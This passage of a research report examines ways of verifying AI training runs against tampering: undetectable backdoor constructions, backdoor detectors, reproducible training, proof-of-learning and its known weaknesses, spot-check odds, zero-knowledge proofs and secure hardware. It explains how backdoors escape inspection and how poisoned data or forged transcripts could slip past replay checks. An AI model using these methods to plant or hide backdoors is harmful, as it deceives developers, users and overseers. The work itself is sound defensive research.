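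Crude changes are easy to detect, but only if someone looks for them. Banerjee would not be surprised if developers were moving too fast to run the necessary checks.

The ranking also leaves out attacks that put bugs into training software to slow a developer down. Banerjee and Aarne consider these plausible but outside the scope of their report. The ByteDance allegations are close to this category. An employee who can change the training code or a grader has much more precise control than an outsider who posts documents and hopes they have the intended effect. An insider's best entry point may be the one the company watches least. That could be post-training data, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies vet less strictly than pre-training data.

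### Could inspecting the finished weights be enough?

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors would escape an examination of the finished model, so an examiner can't ignore how the developer trained it, although that would be much simpler.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest company training a model for a customer can add a backdoor that the customer cannot find by testing. The company keeps a private key, as the XZ Utils attacker did. If an input carries a valid signature made with that key, the model gives the answer the company chose. On other inputs it behaves like an honestly trained model, so a customer looking for a difference would in effect have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

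This result applies to any kind of model, including a language model, as long as the customer can only send inputs and read outputs, as is usually the case with proprietary models. Someone with access to the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed two backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who can read the weights, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

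Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) found in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that one of these two designs gives its owner no real advantage, because other people can do better without the secret. Their own backdoor, which works in networks with many layers, is a secret change that the trainer can make to any input while hardly affecting the output.

Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies three input numbers by 3, 5 and 2, then adds the results. Raising the first number by 1, lowering the second by 1 and raising the third by 1 changes the total by 3 − 5 + 2 = 0. The later layers receive the same total, so the network gives the same output for both inputs. Such a change is easy to find with only three inputs. With thousands of inputs and many totals, all with random multipliers, nobody knows a practical way to find a change that leaves every total almost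 the same. But a dishonest trainer can pick the secret change first and then generate random-looking multipliers to fit it.

For a first layer that reduces n inputs to m totals, Bogdanov and colleagues proved two things:

- **The weights reveal almost nothing.** The statistical difference between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n), leaving aside some smaller factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 totals, that is about 0.1. An inspector with unlimited computing power, shown a network that was equally likely to be honest or backdoored, would guess correctly at most about 55 per cent of the time.
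- **The secret is valuable.** It gives the trainer pairs of different inputs whose outputs are far closer than those of any pair that other people could find. The advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). This part assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies new encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

An inspector with unlimited computing power could find a change that works. But such changes also exist for honestly trained networks of this type, so finding one would not show that the trainer knew about it.

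The theorem does not apply to today's language models. It requires a first layer of random multipliers that training never adjusts, whereas a language model learns the numbers in its first layer. It also requires strict limits on how far the remaining layers can magnify or shrink a difference between two inputs, and developers do not normally build language models to meet those limits. The backdoor could make a network treat two very different images as nearly the same, but it could not make a model write insecure code on command. The researchers tried the backdoor on pictures of ankle boots.

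Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended hidden backdoors to a class of language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical, partly because it requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

Experiments on more ordinary backdoors are encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, built a simple detector that reads the internal activity of language models with planted backdoors. They built it without using the trigger, and it ranked cases where the backdoor was active above ordinary ones more than 99 per cent of the time. The detector works only while the model is processing the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in deployment than for inspecting it beforehand.

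Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, developed a scanner for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. Backdoored models tend to memorise some of the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce such text and searches the text for likely triggers. The scanner would be less useful against a backdoor like the one in the Terminator experiment, where the trigger was never in the training data.

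In these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves and did not try to defeat the detector. Banerjee and Aarne warn that real attackers could design backdoors to evade known detection methods, and that a thorough audit of a model with hundreds of billions of weights would be expensive.

Inspectors also do better when they know something about the training. Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to find a hidden objective that Anthropic researchers had given a model. Three teams succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and training data. Banerjee suggests that a developer with a tamper-proof copy of its data could run all of it through the finished model and watch for misbehaviour, since the data may well contain the trigger. For pre-training data, this would take roughly a third of the computation used in the original training.

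Even the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues designed depends on a single step that someone could check. Their dishonest trainer differs from an honest one only in how it generates the random numbers for the first layer. If those numbers had to come from a public source that the trainer could not influence, the trainer would have no better chance than anyone else of finding a secret change.

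## Whether a training run can be repeated exactly

If an attacker swapped a checkpoint or altered a library in the original run, a second run on clean machines would produce weights with a different hash. As with software, this comparison is useful only if two untampered runs produce identical results, and training runs don't do so by default.

Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible" and its central step "irreducibly stochastic", meaning that nobody can remove the element of chance. If they are right, the third premise of the argument from precedent fails, and AI developers can have no equivalent of Debian's rebuilders.

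### Adding three numbers in a different order

Training uses some randomness on purpose, for example to shuffle the data. This randomness is fairly easy to repeat, and easier to repeat than rounding. The software computes its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed on the same system gives the same numbers.

Computers do most of the arithmetic in training with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

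```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4:   100.4 rounds to 100; adding 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4):   100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101
```

Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true sum was zero, but they got 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

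### What changes the order

The chips used for training split a long sum among many small processors. In the fastest method, each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can vary. Thinking Machines Lab found that most operations in a language model don't use this method, though people often blame it for all the variation in AI output. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on one chip gave the same result each time. The main exception is a step that occurs only in training. To calculate how each weight should change, the software works backwards through the model's attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another.

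Whether a run can be repeated exactly also depends on how much work a chip does at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a chip divides its sums differently when it handles many requests together than when it handles a few. Developers can keep the amount of work constant in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning the model writes answers during the run, and the number being written at once keeps changing.

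A large run uses many machines, each of which calculates an adjustment from its own share of the text. The network then adds these adjustments together, and how it groups the additions may change with the number of machines. The same thing happens when several chips share a single calculation, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

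*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several further differences caused by the type of chip. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's graphics chips replace extremely small numbers with zero, but NVIDIA's normally keep them. The same seed also gives different random numbers on different makes of chip.

A restart can introduce several of these causes at once. When machines fail during a long run, the developer resumes from a checkpoint, perhaps with fewer machines. Resuming with fewer machines changes how the network groups its sums and, with ordinary data-loading software, the order of the training data.

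### From a rounding error to a different model

A difference in the last digit of one weight changes the hash. Differences also tend to grow, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If the gap between two runs grew by 0.1 per cent a step, it would be about 22,000 times larger after 10,000 steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on different types of chip and found that the gap kept widening. The finished models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree on many individual cases.

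Fixing the random seed does not prevent rounding from making repeated runs differ. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) tests a way to train models with less memory. Every experiment had a fixed seed, but repeated runs still differed in prediction error by up to about 0.02 nats, which is roughly a 2 per cent difference in the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token. Rounding sometimes determined whether a run stalled.

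The developers of the open-source program vLLM (2025) point out that reinforcement learning makes small differences worse. A tiny change can alter which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses. The rest of the answer may then differ, which changes the text the model trains on. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), two ways of running a model that would be equivalent in exact arithmetic produced the same output in only 20 of 32 cases.

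### Is training irreducibly random?

The causes above are all specific engineering choices that developers can change. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* gives a small example. When its author repeated a calculation on one NVIDIA system, only 30 per cent of the results matched exactly. The software's general setting for repeatable results did not help, but switching off a single attention library made every result match, even on different machines, without slowing the model. The test used a finished model rather than a training run, but it shows that apparently random variation can come from one replaceable component.

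*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) cites earlier work that exactly reproduced the training of six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. Srivastava and colleagues tackled the harder problem of repeating a run on a different type of chip. They did each calculation with more digits than the model needed and then rounded the result, which usually removed any difference between the chips. Occasionally, the two chips' results fell on either side of a rounding boundary, so one would round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logged its rounding decisions, and the auditor repeating the run copied them when a result was close to a boundary.

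This worked for training an image classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning a language model with 117 million, on every pairing of three NVIDIA chips. But the log for the language model took up about 20 megabytes per training step, and training on several machines was left for future work. The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom to choose which way to round. Srivastava and colleagues think this is far too little to plant a particular backdoor, since the trainer must still use the declared data, but they did not settle the question.

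Developers of much larger models now want repeatable training for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, whose developers rewrote the operations that caused variation. For example, they had each group of processors keep a separate total, then added the totals in a fixed order. They wanted to investigate faults and sudden jumps in the error rate, which is much easier when engineers can reproduce them. *DASH* (2026) reports that exactly repeatable training is increasingly standard in the industry. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* describes a setting for it, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites an NVIDIA guide to it.

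The most complete demonstration of a repeatable training run is Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that the company Gensyn released in September 2026. Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips for about 28 days. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, does every calculation in the same order on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The order of the training data depends only on the random seed and the list of files, not on the number of machines.

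Engineering problems interrupted the run, so Gensyn completed it in seven segments. Each time, it went back to a checkpoint, repeated some steps and confirmed that the hashes matched. Outsiders can download the data and checkpoints and repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on a home computer.

| Work | What it makes repeatable | On which hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training of models with 23 million and 117 million weights | Three types of NVIDIA chip, one chip at a time | 1.2–1.4 times for the trainer, 1.3–1.7 for the auditor |
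| *DeepSeek-V4* | The operations used to train a model with 1.6 trillion weights | DeepSeek's own systems | "Minimal", according to DeepSeek |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Every pre-training step of a model with 1.61 billion weights | NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors | About 5 times |

These results show that training is not irreducibly random. Cesarano and Monperrus are right about ordinary runs, where mismatched hashes are not evidence of tampering, but those runs vary because of how developers choose to train. Similarly, most Debian packages were unreproducible in 2013 because nobody had yet fixed the tools.

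Open-1B is still much smaller than a leading commercial model, and nobody seems to have published an exact repetition of a complete run at the largest scale. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider exact replay difficult to deploy in heavily optimised training and prefer a check that tolerates small differences.

Open-1B was also trained without reinforcement learning. vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives instructions for exactly repeating reinforcement learning on a model with half a billion weights, and newer work such as *Detent* (2026) aims to make the stage in which the model writes answers repeatable at close to normal speed. But even if the arithmetic is repeatable, a hired rater may give the same answer a different score the second time, and a website may return a different page. The developer would have to record these responses and treat them as part of the input.

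### The price of exactness

Software developers can usually remove a timestamp without slowing the build, but forcing a chip to add numbers in a fixed order may slow every training step. *DASH* found that the repeatable version of a widely used attention program could process up to 37.9 per cent less data in the same time, though scheduling the work better made the affected part up to 1.28 times faster.

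Gensyn's slowdown is much larger, and the headline figure understates it. On six machines, ordinary software trained the same model 5.2 times as fast as RepOps, even though a slow network held the ordinary software back. On a single machine, it was 6.8 times as fast. Neither figure includes the time RepOps spent computing a hash of the model at every step. Counting that time raises the six-machine figure to about 6.7.

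Gensyn also reduced the slowdown by using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. With the more usual 16-bit numbers, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than ordinary software on one machine. The 8-bit model's final loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of an ordinary 16-bit version, so it typically gave the correct next token about 18 per cent less probability.

DeepSeek probably reports much less overhead because it had an easier task. It needed the same result on its own systems, while Gensyn needed the same result on almost any computer. The easier standard may be good enough for an outside check if the second party can get the same chips and software. But if someone had tampered with the chip's design, a second run on identical chips could repeat the effect. Gensyn's approach avoids this by allowing checks on different makes of chip. However, RepOps is proprietary, and everyone who checks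 Open-1B with it depends on Gensyn's library, much as several rebuilders can depend on one compiler.

### What a second run would cost

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate for a large model. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each weight in use. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of its weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

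```
6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion  ≈  10^25 operations
```

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best. If it averages 40 per cent of that in practice, the run takes about 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips. If each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a second run would cost about $17 million, and the roughly 32,000 chip-hours that Gensyn used to train Open-1B would cost about $80,000.

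The estimate leaves out post-training. It is also probably low for the leading proprietary models, whose developers don't publish the necessary figures. DeepSeek estimated that its model was three to six months behind the best ones in reasoning. Repeating a run that used ten times as much computation would cost about $170 million.

Slower training can add more to the cost than a second run does. If training can be repeated exactly at almost no extra cost, as DeepSeek reports, a second run raises the total for this model from $17 million to $34 million. If exact repeatability makes training five times slower, the developer would pay about $84 million for the first run and someone would pay the same again for the second, bringing the total to ten times the cost of a single run at normal speed.

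By comparison, most software packages take minutes to build. Even if a package took an hour on a machine that rents for $1 an hour, the second training run would cost as much as 17 million rebuilds. Debian has tens of thousands of packages, so the same money could rebuild all of them hundreds of times. Rebuilding is cheap enough that volunteers can run Debian's rebuilders, and it is reasonable to require three of them to agree. The same rule would cost about $50 million for DeepSeek's model.

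A second run would add much less than 100 per cent to the cost of developing a model, because the developer would not have to pay again for the research, failed experiments and salaries that went into the first. A company that builds several products on one pre-trained model would also need to repeat the pre-training only once.

### A faithful copy of a poisoned recipe

Even an exact repetition can show only that the trainer departed from the declared recipe. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the same limit in its own partial check, which cannot detect an attack if the trainer reports the recipe truthfully. If the declared data contain a backdoor, a second run will reproduce it and the hashes will match, just as rebuilding XZ Utils from Jia Tan's tarball would have reproduced the backdoored library.

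Open-1B could be vulnerable to poisoned data that repeating its training would not reveal. Its training data consist of 332 million documents from four public collections, and Gensyn relied mainly on the filtering that the collections' developers had already done. If an attacker had planted 250 malicious documents in one collection, which was enough to poison the models in Anthropic's experiments, they would make up fewer than one in a million of the training documents. Everyone who repeated the affected steps would train on the same documents, get the same weights and certify the run as genuine.

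Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove a model's biases, but they go too far in writing that it makes an auditor "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The auditor would know exactly which documents the model was trained on, but not what it learned from them.

The other entry points have similar gaps:

| Entry point | A clean second run would expose | It would reproduce |
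|---|---|---|
| Third-party code | A library altered on the original machines | A malicious version that the recipe itself specifies |
| Training data | Documents added or removed without being declared | Poisoned documents in the declared data, including text from a tampered helper model |
| Order of the data | An order that differs from the declared one | A harmful order that the recipe specifies |
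| Reward signals and graders | A grader changed during the run | A grader that was already tampered with, or false scores recorded as input |
| Settings | A setting that someone overrode at the start | A harmful setting that someone approved |
| Saved checkpoints | Weights swapped between stages | A backdoor in the model the run started from |
| Hardware and low-level software | Tampering confined to the original machines | A flaw that both sets of machines share |

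An attacker who knew that someone would repeat the run would probably choose an attack that repeating it would not expose. For example, an employee who could no longer swap a checkpoint undetected might add poisoned examples to the approved post-training data, where only review and screening could stop them. This attack would leave more evidence, because the employee would have to keep the examples in the declared data. Removing them before the second run would keep its result from matching the first.

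## Checking a training run without repeating all of it

Retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for ways to check a training run by repeating only small parts of it. These checks require a training transcript, a record of the run's data, settings and checkpoints. The trainer commits to this record by publishing its hash, so that any later change can be detected.

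### Replaying random segments

Jia and colleagues proposed an early scheme of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. Later schemes differ in many details, but most work in roughly this order:

1. The trainer declares the recipe: the starting weights, code, settings and data, including the order of the data.
2. During the run, the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, say, which divides the run into segments.
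3. The trainer hashes all the checkpoints, combines the hashes into a single one and publishes it.
4. A public random number that did not exist before this commitment determines which segments the verifier will check.
5. The trainer hands over the checkpoints from the start and end of each chosen segment. The verifier confirms that they match the published hash, repeats the training in between, and compares its own result with the trainer's.

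The single hash in step 3 usually comes from a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes the checkpoints' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. To show later that a particular checkpoint was among a million in the tree, the trainer reveals only about 20 other hashes.

The verifier must randomly choose which segments to repeat only after the whole run has finished. If the verifier reveals the choices in stages, a trainer who has seen the last one can fake everything that follows. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in their own design in *SciCheck*. Each segment must also start from the weights the previous one ended with, and the last must end with the released model. Otherwise, a trainer could submit the transcript of a clean run along with the weights from a different one.

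### How attackers got past the early schemes

Rounding prevents most training runs from being repeated exactly, so proof-of-learning accepts a replay that ends close enough to the recorded checkpoint. An attacker can exploit this tolerance. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later work showed that a dishonest trainer can construct a false transcript that passes the check with less computation than honest training requires. *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*, a 2023 paper by Fang and colleagues, discusses this problem.

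Su and colleagues tested how much harm an attacker could do within the tolerance by pushing a model's training towards wrong answers on chosen inputs as strongly as the check allowed. Their version of proof-of-learning measured the distance between the two sets of weights as a single number. With Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, no attack succeeded when the verifier compared weights after every step. With 400-step segments, 31 per cent succeeded, and with 2,000-step segments, all of them did. Longer segments need a looser tolerance because differences between honest runs build up. Against an image classifier, 60 per cent of attacks succeeded even with one-step segments.

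In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed proof-of-training-data, which depends less on replaying. A model briefly memorises text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the data that the transcript places just before it, and the verifier can test this by running the checkpoint on that data. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, point out that a model can memorise all the declared data and still have trained on other data. The method is therefore weak at detecting undeclared additions, which is how an attacker would most likely plant a backdoor. In Su and colleagues' test on Qwen3-4B, 86 per cent of the attacks succeeded under this check, the same share as with no check. Both schemes assume a verifier who can see the training data.

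### The chance of catching a small change

Even a perfect comparison only helps if the verifier replays the right segment. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the segments, one random draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance that at least one draw finds an altered segment is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − f)^k
```

| Share of segments altered | Chance that 300 replays catch it | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
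|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

The figures in the last column assume that the same segment can be picked more than once. A verifier who avoids repeats and is looking for one altered segment in a million still needs 950,000 replays, nearly the whole run.

Spot checks work well against a trainer who cheats to save money, because saving much money means skipping much of the work, which random checks are likely to catch. An insider who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter far less. Open-1B, the repeatable model described in the previous section, took 80,957 training steps. Suppose an employee had secretly added 250 malicious documents to its data, each in a different step. Replaying 300 random steps would have had about a 60 per cent chance of including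 at least one of them. If the employee had put all 250 in a single step, the chance would have been about 0.4 per cent.

The documents might have less effect if the model saw them all at once, but a single fine-tuning step can do real damage. Seddik and colleagues trained four small models for one step on a batch in which a quarter of the examples were poisoned. The models then refused 69 to 88 per cent of requests that contained the trigger. They also refused 15 to 46 per cent of ordinary requests, so this backdoor would have been easy to notice.

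The chance of catching a single altered step equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats, so dividing the run differently doesn't help much. A longer segment is more likely to contain the altered step, but it costs more to replay. Repeating the DeepSeek-sized run in full would cost about $17 million, so a 95 per cent chance of catching the step would cost about $16 million.

A verifier can improve the odds of catching tampering by choosing some segments deliberately. Olmo 3's post-training used under one per cent as much text as its pre-training, so a verifier could perhaps repeat all of the supervised fine-tuning and sample only the pre-training. This would cover a stage where an employee can have a precise effect on the model with little data. The verifier could also replay every segment next to a restart or a change of stage, because people have more reason to handle the checkpoints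 at those points.

Checking hashes is enough to detect a checkpoint swapped after the training machine committed to it. But an employee who controls the software that writes the transcript can record the swapped weights as the result of an ordinary segment, and only replaying that segment would expose the swap.

Su and colleagues try to make up for missed segments with a financial penalty. In their scheme, OVIG, a company that trains a model for a customer loses a deposit if any replay fails. They calculate that a deposit of about $493 is enough for a fine-tuning run of a million steps, of which the verifiers replay 5 per cent. The calculation works only if a cheat is more likely to fail than an honest company. They assume 0.5 per cent of honest runs will fail because of rounding, which is far more than the 0.03 per cent chance of catching a one-in-a-million change with 300 replays. No deposit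 would be large enough to deter such a change. A deposit would also do little to deter an employee, who doesn't pay it.

### Cheaper and stricter replays

Researchers have since tried to make each replay cheaper, to tighten the comparison, or to let the trainer keep its data private.

Proof-of-Training-Steps, a scheme from Seddik and colleagues (October 2025), reduces the computation needed. After a training step, an auditor repeats the update for only the model's last layers, which turn its internal calculations into probabilities for the next token. This took as little as a third of the time of the original step. The researchers tested the scheme on the fine-tuning of four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They repeated honest steps to see how much the results varied, and used that variation to set the threshold for a suspicious difference. When a trainer secretly poisoned 10 per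 cent of a batch, the last layer differed noticeably from the auditor's copy in most of the models. In Llama 3.2, the difference was clear only at 50 per cent, unless the auditor included a few more layers.

Checking every step leaves an attacker no unchecked step to tamper with, but it still adds about a third or more to the computation. Seddik and colleagues report the size of the differences, but not how often a given threshold would catch an attack or reject an honest step. The method needs the same hardware on both sides and an auditor who can see each batch. They also did not test whether an attacker could pass the check by directly editing the earlier layers, which seems possible because the auditor compares only the last ones.

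OVIG (June 2026) makes a stricter comparison. At the end of a replayed segment, the verifier calculates how the same batch of data would adjust its own weights and the trainer's, then compares the two adjustments weight by weight. It checks the full range of differences because an attack concentrated on a few weights can be hidden by a single average. To set the tolerance, Su and colleagues recorded this range during honest training on ten types of chip from two makers, then tripled the resulting limits as a safety margin.

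The experiments used models with up to four billion weights, though most of the language-model tests trained only about 25 million of them. The replays exposed every attack tested, including leaving out a tenth of each batch and changing one token of the input. The targeted nudging that had defeated proof-of-learning never succeeded, even with segments of 2,000 steps. Before the safety margin was added, at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps failed. With the margin, 1.1 per cent of segments failed when the verifier used limits set on a different data set.

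Five verifiers who each replay 5 per cent of a run add 14.3 per cent to the computing required. Longer segments also reduce the records the trainer has to keep, from 91 terabytes at one step to about 46 gigabytes at 2,000 steps. But the perfect detection rate applies only to segments that the verifiers replay. If they replay 5 per cent, a single altered segment goes undetected 95 per cent of the time. OVIG also assumes that most verifiers are honest, that someone set the limits honestly, and that all verifiers can see the data. It does not cover attacks on the running averages saved with the weights.

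Liu and Sharma's method, Training Witnesses (September 2026), lets the trainer keep its data and training method private. A checking program runs beside the training code on the trainer's own machines. It hashes each batch, records a fingerprint of the weights at every step, and replays a random 1 per cent of steps during the run. Outsiders receive a signed certificate that they can check without repeating any training.

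The fingerprint consists of random weighted sums of the model's weights. If the program takes 20 sums for each row of weights, an attacker who edits a row must almost certainly change at least 21 of its weights to keep every sum the same. This makes it harder to hide a small edit between two training steps. Liu and Sharma also tried to train a model to behave differently while keeping its fingerprint the same, but the fingerprint still exposed every version.

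In tests on two chips, with models of 100 million to two billion weights, the program increased training time by up to 19 per cent and memory use by up to 11 per cent. It caught nearly every attack that added, removed or replaced as much data as known poisoning attacks need. However, Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly through the run. If an attacker put it all into one step, there would be only a 1 per cent chance of that step being replayed.

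The certificate is also reliable only if the checking program is, and that program runs on a machine that the suspected attacker may control. Liu and Sharma scramble the program to hide its keys and assume that the trainer cannot extract or modify it. That may be enough to discourage exaggerated claims in research papers, the problem they set out to solve, but it is a weak defence against a state-backed insider at a large developer.

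SciCheck (November 2026) is useful mainly as a test of the formula, because its models have only 100,000 to 500,000 weights. Nguyen and colleagues replayed ten segments per run. When a trainer had faked 10 per cent of a run, the formula predicts that at most 35 per cent of runs should pass, and 31 to 49 per cent did, depending on the type of model. When the trainer had faked 30 per cent, the prediction was 3 per cent, and 2 to 4 per cent passed. One faked run passed even though the verifier replayed a partly faked segment, because the tolerance for that model was loose.

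Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from summary statistics, without replaying any training. This caught some crude tampering, but none of the detectors distinguished faked runs from honest ones much better than chance. A forger can copy the statistics from a genuine stretch of training. The full check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier trains a reference model first. The verifier also needs access to the data. The check rejected no honest runs for two types of model and 4.4 per cent for the third. By the researchers' own calculation, it would catch someone who tampered with a single segment only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time.

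### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that convinces a verifier that a calculation is correct while hiding the private numbers in it, so it can be used to check every step of training without revealing the data. Existing proofs of training show that the final model follows, step by step, from the committed data and a random seed (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*).

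The trainer first commits to the data and weights. Software then rewrites the training as a huge set of equations that all hold only if every operation gave the right result. To avoid checking the equations one by one, the verifier can use a common technique called sumcheck, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes. Sumcheck can check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the trainer must give an answer consistent with its previous one. A trainer who misstated the sum would almost certainly contradict itself. For operations that are awkward to write as equations, the trainer proves that each input and output appears together in a table of correct pairs.

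A cryptographic proof of a whole run would expose a changed step, an undeclared document or a chip that miscalculated, however small the change. The verifier would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that implements it. But the trainer would have to reveal the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the public proof, or the procedure for checking it, essentially contains the method, which is often a trade secret.

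The main obstacle is the computing time needed to produce a proof. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presented a system called Kaizen. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier.

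Proofs of training for language models have so far concentrated on LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on. *VeriLoRA* (2025) handles models with up to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days, compared with about 42 minutes for the training. The proof must account for every intermediate result, so proving one step for a model with seven billion weights uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fits on a chip only because the software handles one layer at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system, at 17 to 31 seconds a step. A laptop can check its proof for a whole run in about a fifth of a second.

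Such systems are far too expensive to use for pre-training a leading model. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring the $17 million run to $8.5 trillion. They also object that existing proofs use whole-number arithmetic, while chips train with rounded decimals, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that took place.

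Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper design. The trainer would make its arithmetic exactly repeatable and publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. The auditor's device would record the traffic between machines, so that the trainer could not invent a run. The auditor would then demand proofs for randomly chosen parts of the calculation. The researchers expect this to add about 2 to 10 per cent to the training cost, not counting the proofs. Nobody has built the system yet, and they think a working prototype would take about three years. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning or models that, like DeepSeek-V4, use only some of their weights for each token.

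Because the design checks only samples of the run, it can again miss a small change. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also relies on random samples and recorded network traffic. Its preferred plan is to repeat the sampled work on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as an option if they mature.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove the training run by proving only a test result. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well those weights predict them. The main calculations take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, no matter how long the training lasted. The trainer cannot prepare a special model for the test, because it commits to the weights before seeing the texts. But the proof covers only the finished model, so it does not show whether the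 trainer changed training steps or used undeclared data. A backdoored model would also pass unless one of the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can sign a statement about the program they are running. The maker builds a private key into each chip. When a program starts in a protected mode, the chip hashes the program's code, signs the hash, and prevents administrators and other software from accessing the program's memory. If the program also hashes its data and the checkpoints it saves, the signed statements can link the code, data and weights. A verifier can then check whether the code's hash matches the approved training program's hash, without seeing the data.

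Training on secure hardware covers every step rather than a sample, and the trainer performs the training only once. NVIDIA's H100, the chip that Gensyn used for Open-1B, already has a mode for this. Xia and colleagues describe secure hardware as fast. But a large run uses thousands of chips, and the protection must also cover the traffic between them.

Secure hardware would make an attack like SUNSPOT much harder, because malware elsewhere on the machine could not alter training code in protected memory. It would not stop an attacker who got a malicious library into the approved program, because the chip would sign the hash of the whole program, including that library.

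The verifier also has to trust the chip maker and the design of the protected mode. Su and colleagues cite recent work showing that AI programs in this mode can still be vulnerable to attacks through the processor's inner workings or the host machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a handful of companies control the designs, which is a serious drawback if governments want to check one another's developers. They estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

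### What each method would catch

| Method | A changed training step | Undeclared data | Must the verifier see the data? | Whom or what the check relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Only in replayed segments, and not reliably | Only in replayed segments, and not reliably | Yes | The verifier |
| Proof-of-training-data | Not reliably | Poor at detecting additions | Yes | The verifier |
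| Proof-of-Training-Steps | If it affects the layers compared | Usually, if it is at least 10% of a batch | Yes | The auditor |
| OVIG | In replayed segments | In replayed segments | Yes | Most of the verifiers, and whoever set the limits |
| Training Witnesses | In replayed steps | In replayed steps | No | A scrambled program on the trainer's machine |
| SciCheck | In replayed segments | In replayed segments | Yes | The verifier |
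| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Yes | Yes | No | Cryptography and the proof software |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the approved program is sound | Yes, if the program hashes its data | No | The chip maker |

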